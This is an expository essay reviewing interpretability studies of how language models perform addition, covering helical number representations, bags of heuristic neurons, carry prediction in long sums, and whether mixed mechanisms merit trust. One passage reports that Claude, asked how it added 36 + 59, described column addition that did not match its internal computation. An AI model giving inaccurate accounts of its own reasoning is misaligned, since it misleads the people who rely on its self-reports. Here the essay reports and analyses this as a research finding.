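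Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They found that the models represent a number a by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. The four periods match those of the circles Goodfire described in Llama 3.1 8B, and the line adds a rough measure of the number's size.

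To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. At the most responsive layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 on average. Copying in the actual state for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the helix captures most of what the model uses. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09.

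They then traced the steps of the calculation. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position in the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock because they consider computing the a + b helix the central step. But a Pizza network also produces waves in a + b once its neurons have doubled the angle, so finding the helix doesn't show which of the two a model uses. They acknowledge that they don't know how the neurons build the helix, and that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use together. The a + b helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

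In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that recognises a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of matching answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns or two identical numbers. About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to explain most of its performance on each of the four basic operations, and 91 per cent of these neurons fitted at least one heuristic.

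Deleting all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. It didn't fall further on the covered problems partly because each answer draws on several heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

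The two accounts may describe the same computation at different scales. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b and activates only near its peak will look like a rule for one last digit, while one that follows a wave of period 100 will respond to a range of results. There is a precedent in Yip and colleagues' account of the Pizza, where each neuron doubled an angle only crudely but several hundred together did so accurately. But Yip and colleagues had a formula for the sum of the neurons' contributions, and nobody has one that accounts for all the heuristics in a language model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified account of how these models do arithmetic.

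Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. One path estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz describe three mechanisms. One places the sum near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. The first two would be enough, because 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate were 88, the nearest such number would be 85, so a poor estimate should produce errors of exactly ten.

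This is the best case for the common-core view outside modular addition. As in Goodfire's account of Llama, the answer is the number in both an approximate coset (the numbers near 92) and an exact one (the numbers ending in 5). Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation works in a related way, with cycles of 10, 100 and so on.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, however, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Siegler had better reason to trust the children's accounts, because their solution times closely matched the counting-up method only when they said they had used it. Claude's explanation shows that it can describe column addition, but it is poor evidence of how the model adds.

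### One number by several routes

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model uses the same internal parts when a problem appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of heuristic neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

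The result suggests that the heuristics aren't tied to the wording of a problem, which counts towards robustness on the graded view. But the copied activity came from the layers where a simple probe can first read the answer, so some of the repairs may have worked by supplying the answer rather than restarting a calculation.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B, which can read both text and images. It can get 52 by adding 17 + 35 or subtracting 91 − 39, with either problem given as text or as a picture. For each of these four conditions, they searched for 22 directions in the model's internal state that control the answer, meaning that copying the state along them from one run into another changes the second run's answer to the first's. When they used the text directions on images, or the reverse, with the operation unchanged, copying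 kept only 53.2 per cent of its effect on average. It kept 91.4 per cent after they rotated and rescaled the changes to fit the new condition. The numbers are therefore arranged in much the same way for text and images, but along different directions inside the model.

They also checked whether this arrangement reflects only the next digit the model will write. Of the 22 directions, 13 have almost no influence on that digit. When two numbers had the same first digit, swapping the state along these 13 directions left the first digit alone but changed the second to match the other number in 77.6 per cent of cases. The model apparently holds the whole result while it writes the first digit.

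These findings support a shared representation of number, but not necessarily a shared way of adding. Juan and colleagues took their measurements in layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its answer, and two different methods could produce the same representation of 52 by then. The shared representation also does not consist mainly of circles. In Gemma4-12B, the 11 directions that best matched waves kept only 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B. A common core for all these models would therefore have to be more general than the circles of the Clock and the Pizza.

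### Carrying in long sums

The limits of a model's method are clearer in longer sums. A language model writes the first digit of the answer before the digits to its right, so it has to predict whether they will produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models do this by looking ahead only one digit, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more.

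With two numbers, the digits in the next column determine the carry unless they add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 per cent of digit pairs. With three numbers, the carry into that column can be 0, 1 or 2, so its digits may not determine the carry out of it when they add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens for 20 per cent of three-digit combinations. A long sum has many columns, and a single wrong carry makes the answer wrong.

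Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They found that its internal state varies smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Looking ahead one digit means keeping only the first term, 1.4, which gives the same carry here but can fail when that term is just below a whole number.

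In their model of the errors, the network estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. Mistakes should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they observed this pattern. For example, if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a true value of 1.97 would give the wrong carry about 38 per cent of the time, while 1.51 would almost never do so.

This is the clearest support for the graded view in the work on language models. On this account, Qwen3-4B follows something close to the right rule for carrying, but with limited precision, and one could measure how well it grasps carrying by the size of the noise. On the any-method view, one would instead have to decide how many errors a method can make before it no longer counts as generalising. But on the lookahead account, a model that looks only one column ahead is missing part of the principle, however precisely it works.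 The two accounts come from different studies, and each could be right about a different model.

### Whether mixtures deserve trust

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to circuits that implement a principle. These mechanisms work in parallel with little central control. As evidence, they cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only in particular cases. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation but largely preserved logical reasoning.

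They think such a mixture weakens the grounds for trusting a model, for two reasons. First, we can't tell from a long record of correct answers whether they came from a unifying principle or from many shortcuts. Second, worse circuits can override a good one. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can overwhelm it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions", than a valid one about apples and fruit.

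One could reply that people also rely on shortcuts and competing processes. Beckmann and Queloz agree, but they see an important difference in people's ability to notice that a shortcut is unreliable, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They think this drive towards simple explanations is what ultimately earns our trust.

Research on children's arithmetic suggests that the contrast is less sharp. The children Siegler and Shrager studied used slower methods such as counting mainly on problems they found hard, which is a sensible way to use a mixture. In Siegler and Shrager's model, a child first tries to recall the answer and counts only if no answer comes to mind strongly enough. A simple threshold is enough to make this choice without deliberate reflection on strategies, and a network could in principle learn one.

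If the argument about trust applied to every mixture, it would also count against Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding. They describe its five frequencies as a glimpse of the same parallel processing. Whether the argument applies depends on how the parts rely on one another. Model A's circles all perform the same calculation and have different weak points, so one can make up for another. Claude's two main paths for 36 + 59 instead divide the work. The estimate of about 92 is too rough to show whether the last digit should be 5 or 4, so it can't protect against an error in the other path.

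Wen and colleagues show that comparing parts of a computation can make it more reliable. They trained small probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from Qwen3-4B's internal state, checked whether the two agreed with the digit the model was about to write, and corrected the digit when they did not. This fixed many of the sums the model would have got wrong. The model often had the information needed for the right answer but didn't use it reliably.
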